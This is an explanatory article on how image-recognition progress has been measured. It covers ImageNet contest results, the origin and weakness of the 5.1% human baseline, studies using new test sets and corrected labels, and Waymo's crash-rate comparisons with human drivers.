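The top-1 error is 75% and the top-5 error is 25%. The organisers give the second picture, which may contain both fruits, as an example of why the top-5 rule makes sense. The rule also helps with the beagle, though there the program's first guess was the wrong breed.

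### From pixels to a category

Convolutional networks came to win the contest. An early one, LeNet-5, recognized handwritten digits in 1998, and it is small enough to follow step by step. Its input is a grid of 32 × 32 pixels, each represented by a number for its brightness.

The first step is convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. Suppose each row of a 3 × 3 filter is −1, 0, 1. On a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with pixel values of 1, 1, 9 in each row, each row gives 8 and the total is 24. On a patch of even brightness, the total is 0. This filter detects vertical edges, and sliding it over the whole image maps them.

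The first layer of LeNet-5 has six 5 × 5 filters. Each filter fits in 28 positions across the image and 28 down, so the layer produces six 28 × 28 maps. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer has only 156 weights, counting one constant per filter. It would need about 4.8 million if every number in the maps had a separate weight for every pixel.

Next the network shrinks each map to 14 × 14 by combining neighbouring values, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less. A second set of filters runs over the shrunken maps and produces 16 new ones. Since these filters work on maps of edges, they can detect combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. The network then shrinks the new maps too, and its last layers combine the remaining values into ten scores, one for each digit.

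An ImageNet network produces 1,000 scores, one for each category, and turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. With only three categories and scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for cup, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The five most probable categories are the network's five guesses.

The weights come from training. They start out random, so the first guesses are useless. For each labelled picture, the training program computes a loss, commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. If the picture above shows a dog, the loss is about 1.4. It would be about 0.1 if the network had given "dog" 90%. A method called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program shifts every weight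 slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process over the whole training set many times.

The network learns to detect features such as edges or ears without anyone specifying them. Alspector and Dietterich show a network trained on faces. Its first layer consists mostly of edge detectors much like those people used to design by hand, and its higher layers respond to patterns specific to faces. The network also has no separate stage for dividing a picture into objects and background, which was the first step in Papert's plan.

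### What changed in 2012

The 2010 winner, a program from the company NEC, also learned from the training pictures, but only in its last stage. People had designed the features, which were recipes for summarising the pattern of light and dark around a point, and the program learned how to weigh them.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that also learned its features, starting from raw colour values. It had 60 million weights. The team trained it on graphics processors, video-game chips that do many multiplications at once. They also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

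AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, or 16.4% without training pictures from outside the contest. The runner-up used hand-designed features and got 26.2%, only about two points better than the 2010 winner.

| Date | System | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.2% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft network (outside the contest) | 4.94% |
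| 2015 contest | ResNet, also from Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The basic method was decades old by then. Alspector and Dietterich attribute its sudden success to much larger datasets, better training algorithms and graphics processors. Li's team was "hardly thinking about neural networks at all" when it built the dataset, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

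AlexNet's win was probably a better guide to what would come next than the later crossing of the human error rate. The win was a clear case of Sutton's bitter lesson, since a general procedure did better than features that experts had spent years designing. Passing the human error rate three years later only required continuing the same line of work.

### Where the 5.1% came from

Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* recounts that the human error rate of 5.1% is that of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, who co-wrote the organisers' paper. Karpathy practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. For each, he chose five names from an on-screen list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures beside each name. He averaged about a minute per picture, or about 25 hours of work, though pictures of dogs, birds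 and monkeys could take several minutes each.

GoogLeNet, the best program at the time, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 pictures, so in 2014 the person was still ahead. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the mistakes of both by cause. The main causes were:

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy (about 76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (about 102 mistakes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
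| Not realising that the category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colours or contrast altered by a photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Karpathy made 46 of his mistakes, well over half, because he didn't know a breed or species well enough or forgot what was on the list of categories. When he got a dog's breed wrong, he could presumably still see that it was a dog. Without those 46 mistakes, his error rate would have been 2.0%, lower than that of any system in the series above. Naming breeds is a real skill and a fair thing to test, but a person who confuses two terriers has not shown worse eyesight than a program that misses a pair of sunglasses on someone's face.

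A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. On the 204 pictures that both people labelled, at least one of them was right about all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people who tried the task informally had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet's error rate had fallen below that median in 2012.

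The date at which machines overtook people depends on which people are used for comparison. It could be 2012 for a casual volunteer, 2015 for a practised student, and later for someone who knew all 120 dog breeds or for two people working together. The human baseline of 5.1% is weak because it rests on so few people, but it does not obviously favour machines. It understates the error rate of ordinary volunteers, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to replace them with a program.

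The sample was small, too. For 1,500 pictures, the standard error of a 5.1% rate is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, so Karpathy's long-run rate was probably somewhere between 4.0% and 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% of February 2015 is well inside that range, and its lead over him amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500. ResNet's 3.57% is outside it. By the end of 2015, then, a machine had very probably overtaken this one annotator on this task. (Some accounts, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), call ResNet the first system to do so. The published figures do not bear that out, since Microsoft's February network was already below 5.1%, but on the statistics they have a point.)

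Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that people would soon be able to beat the best image recognition programs only with "significant effort, expertise, and time".

### "AI now beats humans at basic tasks"

The Microsoft team's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) has the subtitle "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but its text is more careful, warning that the result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Karlsson writes that press reports widely treated the result as the moment when computers surpassed people at image recognition.

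Even experts stopped limiting the claim of human-level performance to a particular dataset. Alspector and Dietterich wrote in 2020 that deep learning had met or exceeded human capabilities in "object recognition", although they called it a narrowly defined task and said such systems were very far from general intelligence.

In 2024 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, stated that "AI has surpassed human performance on several benchmarks" and dated this to 2015 for image classification. That is accurate if "benchmarks" is read strictly. The journal *Nature* then reported on the Index under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Its article said that AI systems such as ChatGPT now matched or exceeded people, or very nearly did, in tasks including image classification. This turned a comparison with one student's results on 1,500 pictures into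 a general claim about people and machines. It also credited the result to a different kind of system, since the networks of 2015 could not hold a conversation and ChatGPT had not taken part in the contest.

Mitchell's reply used the headline as its title, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, and added "Really?" She repeats her warning about benchmarks named after general abilities and lists several reasons a score can be misleading. The test questions may have been in the training data. The system may be relying on close similarity to its training data, or on shortcuts, like a program that detected skin cancer partly by the rulers doctors had placed in photographs of malignant growths. And a good score may not predict real-world performance as it would for a person.

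Leaked answers were not much of a problem for ImageNet in 2015, because the organisers kept the test labels secret. But the test pictures resembled the training pictures by design, since both came from the same kinds of web search.

The organisers' own results also contain some evidence of shortcuts, such as correctly naming a boathouse by recognising the lake beside it. For each category, they took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014, then grouped the categories by the real size of the object. The programs named 96.4% of very large things, such as boathouses and mosques, correctly, one of the best results for any size. When they also had to draw a box around the object, the figure was 73.4%, the worst for any size. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that very large things tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which make the picture easy to name.

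Karlsson goes further than Mitchell and says that AI is "far, far from human performance" at recognising images. Part of his evidence is that Google's commercial image service failed on all three pictures he chose to fool it, while his three-year-old had no trouble with them. Three pictures chosen to fool the service are weaker evidence than the 1,500 he criticises. His argument is stronger when he compares the human baseline to a drug trial with one patient.

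### What the contest could measure

The contest was very good at ranking programs. With 100,000 test pictures, the uncertainty in GoogLeNet's 6.7% was only about a quarter of a point either way, even at the 99.9% confidence level. Every team faced the same hidden test, so the fall from 16.4% to 6.7% in two years was a real improvement at the task. (The series from 2010 is a little less exact, because the organisers changed some of the categories before 2012.)

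Programs had to choose labels from a fixed list for photographs that people had posted on the web and search engines had found. Every picture was supposed to contain something on the list, so a program never had to recognize that a picture showed none of the listed objects. A classifier of this kind still returns five names when shown a stethoscope, even if it has no category for stethoscopes. The score also does not measure whether the program can tell where the object is, what it is for, or what is happening around it. A driverless car needs some of that information, and its pictures come from a camera on a moving roof rather than from people who chose what to photograph.

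Accuracy also varied widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. Taking the best entry for each category, Russakovsky and colleagues found 121 categories with no errors, while the hardest had an accuracy of 59%. Red foxes were easy to recognize, and hooks, water bottles and restaurants were hard. The hard categories can matter more in practice, as water bottles would for a kitchen robot.

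The contest score alone is very weak evidence of general intelligence, because a network with 1,000 outputs needs at least some retraining before it can give any other answer. This doesn't make the contest a bad test of object identification in the narrow sense.

### ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

The organisers ended the classification contest in 2017, but laboratories still use its pictures. Volkov and colleagues write that accuracy on the 50,000 validation pictures remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. Recent papers that report it include those on Meta's DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2, both from 2025. Researchers now usually count only the first guess, so the numbers look worse than those from the contest years. Volkov and colleagues measured several models against the original labels, leaving out pictures that contain none of the 1,000 categories:

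| Model | Type | First guess correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02 | image classifier | 91.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (its "g" version) | model that matches pictures with text | 86.7% |
| DINOv3 | image classifier | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose model | 72.5% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, handles by far the widest range of tasks of the four, but it comes last. Using ImageNet scores to measure progress towards general intelligence would therefore rank these systems almost backwards. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels are wrong, which explains some of the gap. With corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gains about five points and EVA-02 almost nothing, so EVA-02's lead may partly reflect how well it has learned patterns specific to the dataset.

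Human labels are also an unreliable standard for harder pictures. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an experiment on nearly 3,000 pictures for which trained annotators had rejected ImageNet's label. The annotators reviewed the pictures again, choosing from their team's earlier answer, the original label and two models' answers without knowing the source of each. About half the time, they accepted the answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either alone or together with their team's. For pictures with a single correct category, they judged their team's earlier answer completely wrong about half the time.

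## Image classifiers tested on new pictures and corrected labels

ImageNet's test pictures closely resembled its training pictures, so a good score did not show how well a classifier would do on pictures from elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later given. From 2018 onwards, several groups measured its effect by testing classifiers on new or altered pictures. Other groups kept the old pictures and corrected the labels. Results on the new and altered pictures suggest that ImageNet scores overstate what a classifier can do, but the corrected labels suggest that the later scores understate it.

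### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 categories, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. For each picture they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. They then chose pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set. They called the new set ImageNet-V2, or V2.

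Every classifier did worse on V2, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. These are some of the results, counting only the first guess:

| Classifier | Original pictures | V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

With five guesses, the best classifier fell from 96% to 90%, which undid about five years of progress.

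One suspicion was that researchers had spent those years tuning their classifiers to the old test pictures. Later classifiers had gone through more of this tuning, so they should have gained little on V2. They didn't follow that pattern. A straight line fitted the results well:

V2 accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A classifier ten points better on the old pictures was therefore about eleven points better on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The level of the scores did not carry over to the new pictures, but the progress measured by the contest was real.

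Recht and colleagues also made two easier versions from the same pool of candidates. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on V2, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73. It fell by 3.2 points at a frequency of 0.85 and rose by 2.1 at 0.93. People had checked the pictures in all three versions and found them correctly labelled. How strictly they filtered the pictures changed accuracy by about 14 points, enough to undermine most claims about human-level accuracy.

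### Whether V2 was a fair copy

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the copying procedure accidentally made V2 harder. They note that the votes of about ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, and compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. After ten flips of each coin, about one fair coin in 1,024 will have landed heads every time and will look just like a rigged coin, but it will still land heads only about half the time on later flips.

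Nobody had yet filtered the Flickr candidates, and most were less clear than ImageNet's pictures, so some of those that matched ImageNet's pictures in the vote did so by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for V2. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

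Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop in accuracy on V2 to pictures that show several things. By their count, about 48% of V2 pictures have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the originals, and the usual scoring accepts only one. They tested 315 classifiers and found drops of 6 to 14 points with the usual scoring. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drops were 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the classifiers dropped by less than one point.

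Some of that improvement may have arisen because the V2 annotators listed more of the objects in each picture, which would give classifiers more ways to be right. Different teams had relabelled the two sets by different methods, and a separate estimate, based on 1,000 pictures from each set, put the shares of pictures with several labels much closer together, at 34.4% and 30.0%.

Both criticisms make the drop seem less mysterious, but they don't show that people would have had the same trouble, and people who later took both tests did not.

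### Ordinary objects at odd angles

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changed the pictures much more. When people post photographs of chairs, the chairs are usually upright and in rooms where chairs belong. A classifier trained on such photographs can use the room as a clue that the object is a chair.

ObjectNet's makers removed this help by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions. Each set of instructions specified one of four kinds of room, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as "front" and "top", turning into the required position, and the worker turned the object to match. For nearly all categories, workers saw no sample picture, so that they would not look for a typical example. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 of them, in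 313 categories.

ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet. On these, six classifiers, from AlexNet to PNASNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer classifiers still did better than the older ones, as on ImageNetV2, but the gap between the two test sets stayed large. The ObjectNet photographs were easy in some respects, since most objects were near the centre of the picture with little or nothing in front of them.

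*ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* (2020) argues that the classifiers should have received only the part of each picture containing the object, not the whole cluttered scene. It suggests either cutting the objects out or testing programs built to find them. Finding an object and naming it are indeed separate tasks. But ImageNet's photographs are often cluttered too, and classifiers also receive those whole, so clutter alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 40 points.

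*Objaverse* (2022) tested classifiers on computer-generated images of three-dimensional models, each shown from 12 random angles against a plain background. Classifiers scored far worse when judged on one random angle than when a correct answer from any of the 12 counted. Some of that difference comes from having 12 chances, so it overstates the effect of the angle.

### Altered pictures

An object's shape and texture nearly always match in a photograph. An elephant has both the outline and the skin of an elephant, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the classifier used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), separated the two by giving one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) mostly used texture.

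When the researchers trained a network on pictures whose textures they had replaced at random, it relied more on shape and was more accurate on pictures altered in other ways. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, where texture was a convenient clue, and the contest could not penalise it.

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. In a famous case from 2014, a network correctly classified a picture of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon after such a change.

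The method uses back-propagation to calculate how each pixel, rather than each weight, affects the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes are enough. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that a category's score is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving every value one step in the worst direction changes the score by about 150. Steps in random directions mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.4. Real networks are more complicated, but over such small distances they behave enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

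Adversarial examples show that a classifier can fail where no person would. They are weaker evidence about everyday reliability, because random changes of the same size rarely do much harm and the changes a camera introduces aren't selected to cause errors. Vulnerability to adversarial changes also seems to be separate from the loss of accuracy on new pictures. Recht and colleagues remade CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories, and found that a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes lost about as much accuracy on the new version as an ordinary classifier with the same original score would have. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce adversarial vulnerability in models that match pictures with text.

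### Corrected labels

Researchers began relabelling test pictures because they suspected that many of the classifiers' remaining errors were mistakes in the original labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used 19 models to generate candidate labels for the 50,000 validation pictures, then picked six models whose candidates covered nearly all the valid labels. The team kept the original label wherever all six models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each candidate label was present. A picture could now have several correct labels, and the team dropped pictures that had none.

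ImageNet's original labels were right 90.0% of the time when scored against the new labels, and two classifiers scored 90.5%. Those classifiers' answers were therefore a slightly better guide to what was in a picture than ImageNet's own labels, so a test scored against the original labels can't measure much further improvement.

The same study found that recent progress had been smaller than it looked. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new labels among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

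The category "desktop computer" shows how this could happen. Most of its pictures also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are categories of their own. A program that picked at random among the correct answers would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which correct answer ImageNet's labelling procedure tended to record. Corrected labels therefore raise the scores of later classifiers but make their gains over earlier ones look less impressive.

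Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand the 676 apparent mistakes that a Google network with three billion weights made on about 20,000 pictures. These pictures already had several permitted labels. A panel of five researchers discussed the doubtful cases. In one, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though it had no taxi sign. The panel recognised the city from a bridge in the background, checked what its taxis looked like, and judged the label correct.

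Reviewers decided that about 44% of the 676 apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the answer was right, the picture was unclear or the label was at fault. This raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough, would be obvious to a person who understood the categories.

This method somewhat favors the classifier. The panel reviewed only the answers that the existing labels marked wrong, so it missed any errors that the classifier and the labels shared. Still, the labels were clearly wrong too often for this bias to overturn the result.

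Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 of the 50,000 validation pictures had exact duplicates in the training set. Duplicates would normally inflate a score, but each of these had a different label in the two sets, so a network that had memorised the training label would have got the validation picture wrong.

### People on the same tests

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) combined new pictures, corrected labels and a much better human comparison than the earlier 5.1% error rate, which came from a single student. Three of the researchers first reviewed 182,597 different answers that 72 classifiers had given for about 40,000 pictures, and marked each one right or wrong. Five researchers then spent about two months training for the human comparison. They practised on difficult groups such as dogs and monkeys, asked a dog-show judge about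 the hardest breeds, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories.

Each of the five then labelled 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 from V2, shuffled together. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures for each category. The median was 26 seconds a picture. Any valid label counted as correct:

| | Original, all categories | V2, all categories | Original, objects only | V2, objects only |
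| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best classifier | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate person overall | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

All five people, including the one who did worst overall, identified objects (the 590 categories of inanimate things) more accurately than the best classifier. The people made most of their mistakes on animals. All five got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers got the same 27 pictures wrong, and 19 of those showed objects.

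On this fairer comparison, the five trained people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the classifiers of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared. By 2020, classifiers had roughly caught up with the best of the five.

Each person's scores on the original pictures and on V2 were within one point of each other, while the classifiers scored 5 to 8 points lower on V2, even with corrected labels. A person's score on one set of photographs is thus a good guide to their score on another, as it would be for most human skills, but a classifier's score was a less reliable guide.

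The human results call for caution because the five people tested also wrote the paper, and three of them had seen the test pictures and their labels while reviewing the classifiers' answers. Those three waited six months before training, and the two who had not seen the pictures did at least as well as the best classifier on both sets. Five highly motivated researchers are also not typical of people in general, though untrained people would presumably do worse mainly because they don't know the dog breeds.

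A classifier later overtook the best person on the original pictures. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues scored that person's answers again after further corrections to the labels. Their best classifier, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6% and the person scored 97.4%, a difference of about 12 pictures in 1,000. On objects alone the person still led by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of only about one picture.

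Both lines of evidence apply to the same classifiers. One with a published accuracy of 90% might really be right about 98% of the time on photographs like ImageNet's, and still do much worse on pictures such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Each figure measures accuracy on a particular set of pictures, not the classifier's true accuracy at recognising objects.

### Larger and more varied training data

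Defenders of the scores reply that classifiers did worse on new pictures because they had trained on too few kinds of picture, and that larger and more varied collections have since closed much of the gap. In 2020 this was not yet true of V2, where the best classifier in Shankar's comparison still lost 5.9 points after training on a billion Instagram pictures.

The newer figures support the reply better. Volkov and colleagues ran two models from 2025 and 2026 on several of the older test sets, including 18,574 ObjectNet pictures. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with text, gave the same answer for 11,916 of the pictures, and about 91% of those shared answers matched ObjectNet's labels. Each model must therefore have been right on at least 58% of all the ObjectNet pictures. PNASNet scored 82.9% on ImageNet and lost at least 40 points on ObjectNet, so it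 scored at most about 43% there.

On V2, the two models agreed on 6,801 of the 10,000 pictures and matched the label for 89% of those. When they agreed on an ImageNet picture, their answer matched the corrected labels about 95% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to labelling errors in V2. This assumes that the models are as reliable on V2 as on the original pictures, which the earlier experiments had put in doubt. Some of the difference could still be due to distribution shift.

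These models also differ from PNASNet in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Results on 410 ImageNet pictures of drawings, toys and statues are a little more specific. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on single-category pictures in general, while GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points less accurate and SigLIP 2 about 4. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from both text and pictures helps a model recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, which fits with the texture experiments. But the classifier EVA-02 lost only 4.2 points and named more of these pictures correctly than GPT-5.4.

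Classifiers can also reduce the V2 drop without training on extra pictures. Of those that Anzaku and colleagues tested, only members of the VOLO family had a drop below one point on both of the study's fairer measures, and they used no pictures from outside ImageNet. They were trained with labels for separate patches of each picture as well as a single label for the whole, which may have taught them to connect names with the objects themselves.

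Researchers now seem to regard V2 as a solved or nearly solved case of distribution shift. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses V2 and the original pictures as a reference for ordinary conditions, and keeps ObjectNet as one of five robustness tests.

### The errors that remain

Most of the original pictures that every classifier gets wrong are mislabelled or show several objects. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 66 classifiers all got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation pictures wrong. Among those that annotators had reached a decision on, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 204 pictures, about 11%, showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 could identify. On V2, 67% of the pictures that all 66 got wrong had a wrong label.

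Those 204 pictures are 0.4% of the set, so the original test has little left to measure. A typical classifier fails on more than 0.4%, since each one also makes mistakes that others avoid. Some of these mistakes are still surprisingly basic. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious mistake. The best classifier not used to choose the pictures got 42 right.

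Classifiers also still do worse without an object's surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 objects that their annotators had marked and tested the models on the pieces. EVA-02's score fell from 91% to 58%, and the larger SigLIP 2's fell from 89% to 71%. Many of the pieces were small, which would make them hard for anyone to identify. In a milder version, the researchers kept as much background as they could without including another marked object, and both models scored about 78%. In both tests, many of the objects were ones that the photographer had not meant to feature.

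## Driverless taxis and their record on public roads

A driverless taxi has to recognise whatever is in front of it, including things people would not think to photograph, and respond at once. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, with several engineers from the DARPA races. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Waymo reports 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta.

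### The safety figures

Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. These are the rates per million miles:

| Kind of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
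| Airbag inflated in the Waymo | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, this comes to about 3 crashes with a serious injury, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate, and about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,020. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused.

The proportional reduction in injury crashes is largest for single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, where Waymo's cars had 2 against an expected 72. It is nearly as large where a driver has to notice someone else and give way. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

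Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 45 crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 in which somebody was hurt or an airbag inflated. In 24 of them another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, and in 7 more another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake by anyone, 37 seemed to be mostly or entirely the fault of other drivers. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a Waymo's front wheel fell off. The reviewers had only Waymo's account to judge from, but there is little doubt about who is at fault in a rear-end collision at a red light.

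### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars. The data on human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers limit the comparison to passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

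A comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to count the same thing for both. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, though it would look twice as bad beside a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile. For the whole United States in 2022, this method gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, while counting crashes gives 1.9 crashes per million miles.

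The next adjustment is for crashes that aren't reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of crashes with injuries. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 corrects for these and raises it by about 47%. Waymo applies this correction only to the "any injury" row, so the 95% figure for serious injuries doesn't depend on it. Without the correction, the "any injury" benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

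Finally, the researchers adjust for where in each city the cars drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and they do 30% of their driving downtown, so they average 2.2 crashes per million miles. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is the rate human drivers would have with that same mix, which is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

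The estimated reduction in injuries depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in all five cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the benchmark is much higher in San Francisco. An error in the benchmark could change the overall percentage by several points, but it is very unlikely to remove Waymo's advantage, since the smallest reduction in any of the five cities is 65%.

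### Objections to the comparison

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says studies of this kind solve a basic problem by dividing crashes by miles driven, but warns that they are valid only for the conditions they cover. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds for which a company approves its cars. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five warm areas with hardly any snow. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so they can't show whether the taxis do more or less of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher.

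A second objection is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Beating that average is what matters for public health, but it is a lower standard than beating a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for vehicle age. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

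Quartz reports another complaint, that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The best answer so far is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

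The results have also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo has since driven nearly forty times that distance, and the reduction has changed by two percentage points.

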